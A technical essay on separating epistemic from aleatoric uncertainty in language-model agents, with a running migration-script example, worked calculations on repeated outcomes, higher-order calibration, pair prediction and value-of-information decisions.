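The mathematics does not determine which part of the uncertainty is epistemic and which is aleatoric. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2025) proves that total uncertainty can be split in two by conditioning on any random variable, under any concave measure of uncertainty (one for which the uncertainty of an average distribution is at least the average uncertainty of the distributions in it). The split is valid whether the variable is a set of model weights, a user's intention or the roll of a die.

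Walha and colleagues keep the labels of Hou and colleagues but replace the entropy. Ordinary entropy treats two answers as either the same or different, so "somewhat high" is as far from "extremely high" as from any other answer. Their spectral decomposition instead places the answers in a table of pairwise similarities, divides the table by the number of answers, and takes the entropy of its eigenvalues. For two answers with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are

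$$\frac{1+s}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1-s}{2}$$

Two unrelated answers ($s=0$) give 1 bit, two identical answers ($s=1$) give 0 bits, and a similarity of 0.8 gives 0.47 bits. Applying this measure to all the answers together gives the total uncertainty. Applying it separately to the answers for each clarification and averaging the results gives the part labeled epistemic, and subtracting that average from the total gives the part labeled aleatoric.

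This finer scale suits answers that differ by degrees, but it could mislead an agent that is about to act. Two predicted observations may have almost the same wording even though a table still exists in one and is gone in the other. Lin and colleagues make the related point that whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences for the task as well as on the meaning of the text.

### Stated probabilities and sampled outcomes

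A language world model can output a probability, such as "50% chance of failure", or predict an outcome, such as "it fails". In the second case, one can sample many predictions and count the failures. The two procedures may give quite different distributions to split into epistemic and aleatoric parts.

| Responses in 100 samples | Entropy of the sampled responses | Entropy of each stated forecast |
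|---|---|---|
| "50% chance of failure" every time | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| "It fails" 50 times, "it works" 50 times | 1 bit | No probability stated |
| "Certain to fail" 50 times, "certain to work" 50 times | 1 bit | 0 bits |

A method that measured only variation among responses would find no uncertainty in the first row, even though the model's stated prediction there is as uncertain as possible for two outcomes. The third row looks like an ensemble split evenly between predicting 0 and predicting 1, which would make the full bit of uncertainty epistemic. But the same weights produced every response, and the rest of each response may only justify whichever word was sampled first. None of the rows shows whether the script is in the RANDOM or the UNKNOWN case.

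Sampled outcomes also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how often a language model chooses its less likely words. If a single word decides the outcome, temperature $T$ changes its probability $p(y)$ to

$$p_T(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/T}}$$

Suppose the model gives "fails" a probability of 0.7 at temperature 1.

| Temperature | Share of samples that predict failure | Entropy |
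|---|---|---|
| 0 (always the likelier word) | 1 | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.62 bits |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.88 bits |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.97 bits |

The server and the model's weights are the same in every row. Hou and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, so their entropies would have been different at another temperature. In a real example from Taparia and colleagues, the language model Gemma 3 27B was asked who voiced Gomez in a cartoon version of *The Addams Family*. It always answered correctly when it chose the most likely word at each step, but sometimes answered incorrectly at a higher temperature.

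Training after the initial text prediction can have a similar effect. Suppose the script fails on 70 per cent of runs, and the model gets a reward of 1 whenever it predicts the outcome correctly. A model that predicts failure in 70 per cent of its responses and success in the rest gets an average reward of $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$, while one that always predicts failure gets 0.7. The reward therefore favours a model whose answers don't vary, even though the outcomes are as random as before. Training on human feedback can also make a model's stated probabilities less reliable and more overconfident, according to a finding by Kadavath and colleagues that Lin and colleagues cite.

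Cox and colleagues cite earlier research in which superficial changes to a prompt, such as changing capital letters to lower case or altering the spaces between fields, sometimes produced dramatically different responses. Some variation is also just the normal variety of language. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) classifies the many valid continuations of a story as aleatoric uncertainty, but a failed migration is no less certain because two reports word it differently.

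Sampled entropy depends on the model, the prompt and the sampling method. The case for treating it as a forecast is strongest at temperature 1 in a model trained only to predict text, because that training rewards probabilities that match observed frequencies. Even then, it measures total uncertainty and does not separate the aleatoric part from the epistemic part.

### Two numbers for an agent in conversation

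Kirchhof and colleagues argue that dividing uncertainty into two kinds is too limited for agents that talk to users. They consider a conversation with transcript $x_t$ at time $t$. Given only $x_t$, the agent cannot reduce its uncertainty about the answer, so one could call that uncertainty aleatoric. But the agent can ask a question and obtain a longer transcript, so one could equally call the same uncertainty epistemic. Following Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, they treat the uncertainty as aleatoric once the agent decides to stop asking questions, and as epistemic again if the agent later thinks of another.

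This is a good argument against a permanent label, but not against one relative to an acquisition class, because the class changes when the agent stops asking or thinks of another question.

A stronger argument is that the two numbers don't show what the agent is uncertain about. Suppose one agent does not know the server's version and another does not know which database the user meant. Both could have 0 bits of aleatoric and 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty, but the first should query the server and the second should ask the user. The two numbers cannot distinguish these agents, just as a single number could not distinguish the RANDOM case from the UNKNOWN case. This objection applies to the concept itself, at least as a complete guide to action, and would remain even if both numbers were estimated perfectly.

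Kirchhof and colleagues propose three research directions. "Underspecification uncertainties" cover tasks and details the user has left open, and "interactive learning" means choosing follow-up questions to resolve them. "Output uncertainties" would express the remaining doubt in words. For example, a model might output that the script fails on the old version and works on the new one, and that the server's version is unknown. This conveys the second-order distribution and identifies what the agent should check. However, the explanation has to reflect the model's actual uncertainty rather than list possibilities common in its training data.

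They also concede that numbers work better than words when the recipient is another automated system, such as one that abstains above a threshold. The case for words is therefore weaker for a world model that reports to a planning program than it is in a chat. The planner lacks a separate figure for each available check.

Kirchhof and colleagues also cite a study of image classifiers by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty ranked images almost identically, with correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. These high correlations are evidence against the estimators. Kirchhof and colleagues acknowledge that approximation errors could explain them. Two quantities can also rise together on a particular set of images without being the same.

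### Proposals with more than two components

Taparia and colleagues propose three components of uncertainty. They suggest clarification for input ambiguity, retrieval or more training data for knowledge gaps, and a different sampling method for "decoding randomness", the variation from sampling. They score each component by varying its source while holding the other two fixed. The scores do not add up to a total, because an ambiguous prompt can also increase the variation from sampling.

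These components suit questions with one correct answer, but none of them represents randomness in an action's outcome. In the RANDOM case, a good world model should predict failure in half its samples, and the framework would classify this as decoding randomness. Lowering the temperature would eliminate the variation between samples, but the script would still fail half the time.

Vashurin and colleagues do include random outcomes. They split the total into residual aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty, and "specification uncertainty", which comes from not knowing the user's intention. If $Z$ is the intention and $\theta$ the candidate model, the entropy version is

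$$H(Y) = \underbrace{H(Y\mid Z,\theta)}_{\text{residual aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(Y;Z\mid\theta)}_{\text{specification}} + \underbrace{I(Y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Suppose the user is equally likely to mean the test copy or the live database. On the test copy, the script fails half the time because of the timing fault. On the live database, it always fails if the server runs the old version and never fails if it runs the new one. These two possibilities are equally likely, and they are the candidate models. The overall failure probability is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit.

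An agent that learned the version would predict failure with probability 0.75 or 0.25. Either prediction has an entropy of 0.81 bits, so the epistemic part is 0.19 bits. If the agent then learned which database the user meant, 1 bit of entropy would remain for the test copy and none for the live database, an average of 0.5 bits. The specification part is therefore 0.31 bits, and the residual aleatoric part is 0.5 bits.

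Vashurin and colleagues present the specification part as the expected gain from clarification. In this example, though, an agent that asks the user first gains nothing, because the failure probability is 0.5 for the test copy and also 0.5 for the live database as long as the version is unknown. The 0.31 bits is what an agent would gain from the user's answer if it already knew the version, because the paper's definition measures clarification against a predictor with perfect knowledge. An agent deciding what to ask next, however, needs the gain given what it knows now.

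Lin and colleagues list five sources of uncertainty for agents: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty, unreliable tools or environments, errors carried forward from earlier steps, and claims accepted from other agents. They suggest responses to each, such as repeating a query when a tool is unreliable or replanning after an early mistake. The list helps locate a problem, but it does not replace the distinction between noise and ignorance, because a tool's wrong answer may be a random fault or the predictable result of a setting the agent has not read. *The Origins of Stochasticity* calls the two-way split "too crude" and argues for a taxonomy based on sources, but accepts that the split may offer an important conceptual foundation.

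In a more ambitious proposal by Papamarkou and colleagues, every component of an agent would output a full probability distribution, and the system would combine these distributions consistently. Lin and colleagues found no agent system that does this in the 120 core papers they collected.

### Naming what varies

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues address the reversed labels by stating what each score measures. Varying a model's parameters measures uncertainty about the model, while varying clarifications measures ambiguity. An ICLR blog post similarly recommends keeping the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" but defining them each time. This resolves the dispute over names, but a researcher may still vary something other than the source of the agent's uncertainty.

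With a world model, it is natural to vary the hidden state of the environment. The agent can add "the server runs the old version" to the prompt, ask for a prediction, and repeat this with the new version. If the model predicts failure probabilities of 1 and 0, and the agent considers the versions equally likely, the mutual information between outcome and version is 1 bit. This is the correct epistemic uncertainty for the UNKNOWN case, and calculating it requires only one set of weights. The single-model problem therefore rules out one way of applying the decomposition, but the RANDOM and UNKNOWN cases still differ, and the difference can sometimes be measured.

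The method can still fail. If the model has not learned how the script behaves on either version, it may predict 0.5 for both. The mutual information is then zero, so the agent's uncertainty about the rules still looks like noise. Varying the prompt can only reveal uncertainty about facts whose consequences the model has already learned.

Lin and colleagues also defend the split on practical grounds, because ambiguity calls for asking the user, while a missing fact calls for retrieval or deferral. A rough estimate can be enough to make that choice. If a read-only query for the version takes a fraction of a second and a failed migration takes hours to repair, an agent should run the query whether the epistemic part is 0.3 bits or 0.6. Large errors in the size of the estimate are therefore tolerable, but mistaking epistemic uncertainty for aleatoric is not, because it can make the agent stop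 asking when an answer is available.

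## The case for separating the two by repeated outcomes

Varying a language model's prompt or weights can reveal only uncertainty that the model already represents. Real-world outcomes provide evidence from outside the model, but most records contain just one outcome per situation, too few to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty without further assumptions. Several researchers therefore propose recording what happens when someone repeats the same action in the same situation.

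### What single outcomes leave open

Suppose a company runs the migration script once on each of $n$ servers that its world model cannot tell apart. The true failure probability $q$ may differ from server to server, and $\bar q$ is its average. If the company picked the servers at random, a particular sequence of results with $k$ failures has the probability

$$\bar q^{\,k}(1-\bar q)^{\,n-k}$$

This formula depends only on the average, which is 0.5 both when every server has the timing fault of the RANDOM case and when half the servers run a version on which the script always fails, as in the UNKNOWN case. We therefore can't tell the two explanations apart by collecting a longer log.

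*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) makes the same argument with X-rays. A model may give a 50 per cent chance that a bone needs a cast because the scans are ambiguous, or because it cannot tell scans that clearly show a cast is needed from scans that clearly show it isn't. If each scan has only one diagnosis, the records look the same either way.

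*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) points out that a learner normally sees at most one outcome for each exact input, so it assumes that similar inputs share a probability. That assumption fails in the UNKNOWN case, where two servers that look identical to the agent have failure probabilities of 0 and 1. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Barber that single outcomes cannot in general show how close a prediction is to the true probability without assumptions about that probability.

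### Training a model to report its own ignorance

Some methods nevertheless train a network on single outcomes to output a second-order distribution. To compute the usual training penalty, one scores probabilities drawn from that distribution against the actual outcome and averages the scores over all draws.

With squared error, this penalises honesty. An agent in the UNKNOWN case should report "0 or 1, equally likely". Half of the draws then match the outcome and incur no penalty, while the other half incur a penalty of 1, so the average is 0.5. If the agent instead claims to know that $q$ is 0.5, its penalty is 0.25. Bengs and colleagues prove that, under squared error and other common penalties, the best-scoring report always puts all its probability on a single value, however little data there is. That value is 0.75 after three failures in four runs, and 1 after one failure in one run.

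The usual remedy is a second penalty, with weight $\lambda$, for departing from the uniform distribution. The same paper proves that a very small $\lambda$ doesn't remove the false certainty, while a very large one prevents the reported distribution from converging on the truth even with unlimited data. The paper acknowledges that a range in between might work, but its simulations of coin tosses suggest that no single $\lambda$ would suit every coin. The table gives the entropy of the reported distribution after 100,000 tosses, on a scale from 0 bits (a single value) to 9.97 bits (uniform). The last column is an approximate calculation of the entropy for a Bayesian who started with a uniform distribution.

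| True chance of heads | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 10$ | Bayesian report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 2.73 | 4.87 | about 2.7 |
| 0.05 | 1.55 | 2.71 | 4.85 | about 1.6 |

The Bayesian is more certain about the biased coin because its results vary less. The trained report is almost the same for both coins, so no single $\lambda$ suits both.

A cleverer penalty would not help. Let $L(R, y)$ be any penalty for the report $R$ when the outcome is $y$. An agent whose belief about $q$ has the mean $m$ expects to pay

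$$m\,L(R,\text{fail}) + (1-m)\,L(R,\text{success})$$

This depends on the agent's belief only through $m$, which is 0.5 in both the RANDOM and the UNKNOWN case. Any report that is best for one agent is therefore best for the other, although their honest reports would differ. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion for two broad classes of penalty. Its theorem, in the January 2023 version, also rules out honesty tying for best, which seems too strong. When there are two outcomes, squared error applied to the mean of the report meets the stated conditions, yet an honest report ties with every other report that has the same mean. The practical conclusion still stands, because a tie does not reward a network for reporting its ignorance.

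Bengs and colleagues infer that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian, with a prior that affects the answer, because the alternative would require observing a sample of true probabilities for the same situation. No such sample can exist, since the true probability there is constant. Repeated outcomes offer a way around this by showing how much $q$ varies among situations that a model treats alike, though they do not reveal $q$ directly.

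### What a second run adds

Suppose the company runs the script twice on each server and restores the database in between. On a server with failure probability $q$, both runs fail with probability $q^2$. If $E$ stands for the average over servers, the covariance between the two results is

$$E[q^2] - \bar q^{\,2} = \text{Var}(q)$$

The right-hand side is the variance of the true failure probability, which is the epistemic term in the law of total variance. The table includes the earlier OPEN case, in which every value of $q$ is equally likely.

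| Case | Both runs fail | One run fails | Neither fails | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RANDOM | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| UNKNOWN | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Mixed (0.1 or 0.9) | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| OPEN | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.083 |

The aleatoric variance is half the chance that exactly one of a server's two runs fails, for example 0.09 in the mixed case. A few servers are enough to tell the extreme cases apart. A single server on which one run fails and the other succeeds rules out the UNKNOWN case. If the RANDOM case is true, the chance that both runs match on each of ten servers is 1 in 1,024.

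The same idea works for quantities such as running times. Half the squared difference between two runs is, on average, the variance of the noise. Johnson and colleagues credit Lahlou and colleagues (2021) with training a model to predict this squared difference. The calculation does not use the model's forecast, so it avoids counting the model's errors as noise, a fault that Jiménez and colleagues found in ensembles. For the network that overestimated migration times, repeated runs would give the correct noise variance of 1 instead of 10, and the other 9 would count as model error.

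Here, epistemic uncertainty means the spread of true probabilities among situations that the model fails to distinguish, rather than the spread of an agent's beliefs. The advantage is that someone else can check this spread against data.

### Predicting many outcomes together

The difference grows with the number of runs. Suppose two companies have scripts that each fail on 10 per cent of servers when run once. At the first, every run has an independent 0.1 chance of failing, while at the second, one server in ten has a version on which the script always fails. For a single run, the predicted probability of failure is 0.1 at both, with an entropy of 0.47 bits. Over 100 runs on one server, the first company should expect about 10 failures, with a standard deviation of 3. The second will see no failures with probability 0.9 and 100 with probability 0.1.

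A joint prediction gives probabilities to whole sets of outcomes, while a marginal prediction covers one outcome at a time. Suppose a server at the second company has no failures in 100 runs. A forecaster who assumed independent runs gave that result a probability of $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003, and receives a logarithmic penalty of 15.2 bits. A forecaster who allowed for the two versions gave it a probability of 0.9 and receives a penalty of 0.15 bits. Their penalties on the first run alone would have been equal. An ordinary scoring rule can therefore reward forecasters for reporting their ignorance honestly when it is applied to joint predictions.

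*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) shows that a broad class of decision problems requires accurate joint predictions. Its examples include choosing combinations of options, predicting outcomes in sequence, and multi-armed bandits, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) is a benchmark built on this idea, which it illustrates with two coins that have the same marginal prediction but different joint predictions. Deep-learning methods differed clearly in quality when the benchmark scored them on joint predictions of ten outcomes. Joint predictions are more general than repeats because they can also cover different inputs, such as one run on each of ten servers.

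### Learning from pairs

Johnson and colleagues turn the covariance calculation into a training method. The training data contain two independent outcomes for each input. The model predicts the first outcome, then predicts the second given the first. The paper compares this to letting a student copy from a neighbour, which helps only if the student does not already know the answer. Seeing the first outcome does not help a model that already gives the true probabilities, because the two outcomes are independent given the input.

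Let $p(y)$ be the predicted probability of outcome $y$, and $p(y \mid y)$ its predicted probability after the model has seen $y$ happen once. The estimated epistemic variance is

$$V(y) = p(y)\,\big[p(y \mid y) - p(y)\big]$$

In the RANDOM case, seeing a failure leaves the failure probability at 0.5, so $V$ is 0. In the UNKNOWN case, the probability rises from 0.5 to 1, so $V$ is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. In the mixed case, it rises to 0.82, so $V$ is 0.16. After training, the method needs no second real outcome, because one can insert a possible outcome as though it had occurred and observe how much the next prediction changes.

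By the central theorem, if a model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, its estimate of epistemic variance, $V$, equals the average squared gap between the predicted and the true probability. This gives a confidence interval, because for any chosen error rate $\beta$, the chance that the gap is at least $\sqrt{V/\beta}$ is no more than $\beta$. If a group of scripts has a predicted failure probability of 0.5 and a $V$ of 0.002, then at least 95 per cent of them have a true probability within 0.2 of 0.5. The guarantee applies to the group as a whole, so the true probability for any one script may fall outside that range.

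Another result concerns outcomes that are actually impossible. The chance that a predicted outcome has a true probability of zero is at most 1 minus the average of

$$C(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(y \mid y)}$$

For a predicted failure, $C$ is 1 in the RANDOM case, so failure is certainly possible. In the UNKNOWN case $C$ is 0.5, and failure is indeed impossible on half the servers. The bound is loose in the mixed case, where it allows a 39 per cent chance that failure is impossible, although the script can fail on either version.

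Both results assume calibration on pairs, which a real model achieves only approximately. For two-outcome problems, Johnson and colleagues also give a procedure that uses a separate set of paired outcomes to correct the variance estimate of any model, calibrated or not. Barber's impossibility result does not apply to paired data.

The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small images, each labelled by more than 50 people. The task was to predict what share of people would choose each label. In a harder version, they added extra classes and scrambled the middle of each image. A good estimate of epistemic variance should equal the model's actual squared error.

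| Method | Estimated variance | Actual error | Estimated variance, harder task | Actual error, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Best pair-prediction model | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error almost tripled on the harder task, but its disagreement did not change. This is strong evidence that disagreement can miss what a model has failed to learn, at least on inputs like those in training. The pair-prediction model matched the ensemble's accuracy. A version built on an ordinary network did less well, estimating its error at 0.052 when the actual error was 0.068. The models also sometimes overfitted the small dataset and produced negative variances, which are impossible, so the researchers added a penalty for them.

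A second experiment used a small language model trained from scratch to make true statements about the digits of pi. Many statements about a digit are true, so the model may give one a low probability either because it doesn't know the digit or because it could say something else that is also true. For the 2,506th digit, which the model had not learned, the statement that the digit is spelled "seven" had a $C$ of 0.094, close to the one in ten expected of a guess. "That's an even number" had a $C$ of 0.53. Low confidence therefore reflected the model's ignorance of the digit, not the number of ways to phrase an answer. The share of false statements was usually within the theoretical bound. But $C$ was sometimes above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and it reached about 10,000 in rare cases of malformed text.

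The experiment closest to an agent's situation used a simulated frozen lake with one randomly placed unsafe patch. Expert demonstrators always knew where the patch was, but the model could see it only half the time. Ordinary imitation would teach the model to cross at random when it could not see the patch. Johnson and colleagues instead trained it on pairs of demonstrations that shared the same patch. If the first demonstration crosses at some point, this shows that the point is safe and changes the prediction of the second. The researchers then rejected any path for which $C$ differed from 1 by more than 0.05. Only paths around the lake remained when the patch was hidden, but the model still took the shortcut when the patch was visible. They describe this as a proof of concept, and it concerns the experts' choices rather than the results of the agent's own actions. It still shows how paired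 data can expose a hidden state whose effects look like chance in single demonstrations.

### More than two outcomes

A pair of runs determines the variance of $q$ but not its whole distribution. The mixed case can be compared with a company where the script always fails on 32 per cent of servers, never fails on another 32 per cent, and fails half the time on the rest. In both cases, two runs both fail with probability 0.41, and three runs all fail with probability 0.365. But the average aleatoric entropy is 0.47 bits in the mixed case and 0.36 bits at this company. The predictions first differ at four runs, which all fail with probability 0.328 in the mixed case and 0.343 at this company.

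Ahdritz and colleagues generalise the method to any number $k$ of outcomes per situation. They call a predictor higher-order calibrated if, among all situations that receive the same second-order distribution, the true probabilities follow that distribution. They prove that, for such a predictor, the aleatoric part of the entropy decomposition equals the average true entropy of the outcomes in those situations. Unlike the usual Bayesian guarantees, this result does not require the true rules to be among the candidate models.

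Two outcomes per situation are enough to estimate aleatoric uncertainty when it is measured as variance. Estimating it as entropy takes more outcomes, because entropy depends on finer features of the distribution. Using the failure rate in $k$ runs as an estimate of the true failure probability $q$ gives an average error of at most $1/(2\sqrt{k})$, which is 0.16 for ten runs and 0.05 for a hundred.

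The simplest procedure starts with an ordinary trained model, groups the situations that receive similar predictions, and collects $k$ outcomes for each situation. It uses the observed failure rates in a group as that group's second-order distribution. Under the paper's bound, estimating the distribution of ten-run failure rates to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence requires about 2,100 servers in each group, with ten runs on each. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the bound covers the worst case.

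On CIFAR-10H, the estimates of aleatoric uncertainty became more accurate with more labels per image, and using more than two had a clear benefit. The images with the most epistemic uncertainty relative to aleatoric mostly showed familiar objects, at odd angles or closely cropped, that people could still identify. Those with the most aleatoric uncertainty were mainly poor or ambiguous pictures that labellers had disagreed about.

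The guarantee applies to the average over each group, which may hide differences within it. If a group contains equal numbers of servers from the RANDOM and UNKNOWN cases, the correct estimate of the group's aleatoric uncertainty is 0.5 bits, although the true value is 1 bit for each RANDOM server and 0 for each UNKNOWN one. Ahdritz and colleagues argue that this averaging is inevitable when the predictor cannot distinguish the situations.

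### Repeated answers from one language model

Drawing the repeats from a language model would be much easier than drawing them from the world, but two independent samples from the same prompt can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. If a model predicts failure in half its responses, two samples will both predict failure a quarter of the time. Their covariance is zero whether the uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric, so every case looks RANDOM.

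*To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) proposes iterative prompting, which avoids this by showing the model its earlier answer before asking again. The paper assumes that correct answers to the same question are independent, so a model that matched the truth would not change its prediction after seeing an earlier answer. It uses the dependence among a model's successive answers to derive a lower bound on the gap between the model and the truth.

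The calculation resembles the one for pairs, but the model has had no special training on paired outcomes. It may repeat an earlier answer because text often repeats itself, rather than because the answer is informative about the server. It may also ignore an informative answer, which would make its epistemic uncertainty look aleatoric.

Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, apply a related idea to prompts that contain examples, such as a list of past runs. Some researchers think that language models make approximately Bayesian predictions from such examples. If so, the entropy decomposition should apply, but the model's distribution over the possible rules is hard to extract. Instead, they add auxiliary inputs to the prompt as probes, chosen to give an upper bound on the aleatoric uncertainty.

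Such a bound exists because an extra outcome can never be more informative than knowing $q$ itself. In the mixed case, one imagined run lowers the entropy of the prediction from 1 bit to 0.68, just as a real trial run would. After two imagined runs the entropy averages 0.59 bits, and with more it approaches the true aleatoric value of 0.47. Each figure is an upper bound on the aleatoric part, and subtracting it from the total gives a lower bound on the epistemic part. Jayasekera and colleagues report that their estimates had desirable properties on synthetic and real tasks.

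Both methods examine how a model's predictions depend on one another, so neither can detect an error in the beliefs behind them. Ahdritz and colleagues mention a similar way to get repeats, by training a small model on many answers from a large one. Those repeats are real, but they measure how closely the small model matches the large one, and both could be wrong about the server.

### What a repeat holds fixed

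Real repeats must share the hidden state that the agent is unsure about. If a log pairs runs from two different servers as repeats, then in the UNKNOWN case both runs fail with probability 0.25, and the uncertainty appears to be random. The opposite error can occur when two runs are made within a minute of each other, since both may fail because a backup job has locked a table. The backup's effect is then included in the covariance as uncertainty the agent could resolve, which is helpful if the agent can check the list of running jobs but misleading if it plans to run the script next week.

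Agents that work with software have an unusual advantage here, because an operator can often save the complete state of a virtual machine and restore it before each run. Restoring matters even for a harmless script, since a second migration would otherwise start from the structure that the first one left behind. What the operator restores determines which uncertainty counts as epistemic:

| What stays the same between two runs | Covariance in the RANDOM case | Covariance in the UNKNOWN case |
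|---|---|---|
| Only the description given to the agent | 0 | 0 |
| The server's software and data | 0 | 0.25 |
| Everything, including the order of operations | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An exact replay reproduces the collision, or its absence, every time, so even the timing fault appears as missing knowledge. The middle row is the useful one for an agent about to act on a live server, because the agent can find out the version but cannot foresee the timing. Separating the two by repeated outcomes therefore still depends on a model and an acquisition class, but this dependence becomes a choice about how to run the experiment.

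A sandbox, an isolated environment for trying actions safely, also has to resemble the live system. Otherwise, repeating an action there will be as uninformative as the test runs in Young's example. Restoring a saved state cannot recall an email or payment that has already left the sandbox.

Some outcomes happen only once, such as a patient's health, an example from Ahdritz and colleagues, or the loss of a company's only copy of a file. Pair prediction partly solves this problem because it needs repeated outcomes only during training. A company could run the script several times on copies of many servers, train a model on the results, and consult the model before running the script once on a live server. The guarantees extend to that server if it comes from the same population as the copied ones. For an action that nobody can try beforehand, such as sending a message to a particular customer,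 an agent has only the results of similar past actions and must assume that they share a probability.

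## When to check, abstain or act

An agent could know exactly how much of its uncertainty is epistemic and still not know what to do. Supporters of a decision-theoretic view therefore ask whether an observation the agent can make could change its choice, and whether the improvement would justify the time and resources the observation would take.

Suppose a successful run of the migration script is worth 10 to the company and a failed run costs it 30. Abstaining is worth 0, and a check of the server's version costs 1. If the predicted failure probability is $p$, the expected payoff of running the script is

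$$10(1-p) - 30p = 10 - 40p$$

The expected payoff of acting is positive only when $p$ is below 0.25. At 0.5 it is −10, so an agent that cannot check should abstain. In the RANDOM case, a check would not help because the version does not affect the timing fault. In the UNKNOWN case, a check finds the good version half the time, and the agent then acts and earns 10. Otherwise it abstains, so the expected payoff is $0.5 \times 10 - 1 = 4$.

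Now suppose the predicted failure probability is 0.1. In the RANDOM case, the agent should run the script without checking, for an expected payoff of 6, although the outcome is random. In the UNKNOWN case, one server in ten has the bad version, and checking first gives an expected payoff of $0.9 \times 10 - 1 = 8$.

Checks can also be wrong. Suppose a check identifies the version correctly 80 per cent of the time. In the UNKNOWN case with a failure probability of 0.5, a favourable result lowers that probability to 0.2, and running the script is then worth 2. A favourable result comes up half the time, so the expected gain is 1. Subtracting 1 for the check leaves 0, the same as abstaining.

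| Case | Predicted failure | Act | Abstain | Perfect check, then decide | 80% check, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RANDOM | 0.5 | −10 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| UNKNOWN | 0.5 | −10 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Mixed (0.1 or 0.9) | 0.5 | −10 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| RANDOM | 0.1 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| UNKNOWN | 0.1 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 5.6 |

### The value of information

Let $V(b)$ be the expected payoff of the best action for an agent with beliefs $b$. If a check $e$ can have several results $z$, and $b_z$ stands for the agent's beliefs after result $z$, the value of information is

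$$\text{VOI}(e) = \sum_z P(z)\,V(b_z) - V(b)$$

The agent should check if the expected improvement in payoff exceeds the cost of checking. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) gives the rule for an agent with several possible checks, and credits it to Ronald Howard's 1966 work. The agent compares the expected payoff after each check, minus that check's cost, with the payoff of committing now, and picks the option with the highest value.

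A free check never lowers the expected payoff. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, presents a proof that I. J. Good published in 1967, and reports that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s. Let $g(z,a)$ be the payoff of action $a$ when the result is $z$, multiplied by the probability of that result. Then

$$\sum_z \max_a g(z,a) \;\geq\; \max_a \sum_z g(z,a)$$

On the left, the agent picks the best action for each result, and on the right it has to pick one action for all of them. The two sides are equal when the same action is best for every result.

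In the mixed case, the 80 per cent check is informative but has no value to the agent, because it abstains after either result. A favourable result lowers the failure probability from 0.5 to 0.26 and the entropy of the prediction from 1 bit to 0.83 bits, but running the script still has an expected payoff of −0.4.

Good's theorem is about averages, so a check can still do harm on a particular occasion. In an example in Howard (1983), a company bidding for a contract can learn its competitors' lowest bid in advance. Knowing that bid raises its expected profit, but there is a 1 in 16 chance that it will end up worse off than if it had kept its original bid.

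The difference between RANDOM and UNKNOWN still matters when an agent uses the value of information to decide whether to check. Both have the same predictive distribution, but a perfect check is worth 5 before costs in UNKNOWN and 0 in RANDOM. To compute those values, the agent needs the second-order distribution, or at least the part of it that the check could reveal, but it does not need to split its uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric totals.

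### Uncertainty measured by what is at stake

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, would replace the two labels altogether. They argue that researchers have used the labels for too many different quantities, including the noise in the data, the error of the model and the spread of its parameters. Their alternative starts from a decision and a loss function $\ell(a,z)$, the loss from action $a$ when the truth is $z$. Uncertainty is then the expected loss of the best available action:

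$$h(b) = \min_a E_b[\ell(a,z)]$$

If the action is to guess a number and the loss is the squared error, $h$ is the variance. If the action is to state a probability distribution and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true outcome, $h$ is the entropy. The choice between entropy and variance therefore depends on what the prediction is for. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments*, DeGroot (1962) had already defined the information in an experiment as the expected reduction in uncertainty, and suggested deriving the measure of uncertainty from the losses.

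An agent with a script to run has neither of those two loss functions. Its loss is the shortfall from what would have been best in hindsight, which is 30 if it runs a script that fails and 10 if it abstains from one that would have worked. This gives

$$h(p) = \min\big(30p,\; 10(1-p)\big)$$

| Predicted failure | Entropy (bits) | Expected loss of the best action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3 |
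| 0.25 | 0.81 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 1 |

Entropy is greatest at a probability of 0.5, but the agent would gain most from knowing the outcome at 0.25, where it is indifferent between running the script and abstaining. Entropy is the same at 0.1 and 0.9, but the agent would gain three times as much from knowing the outcome at 0.1.

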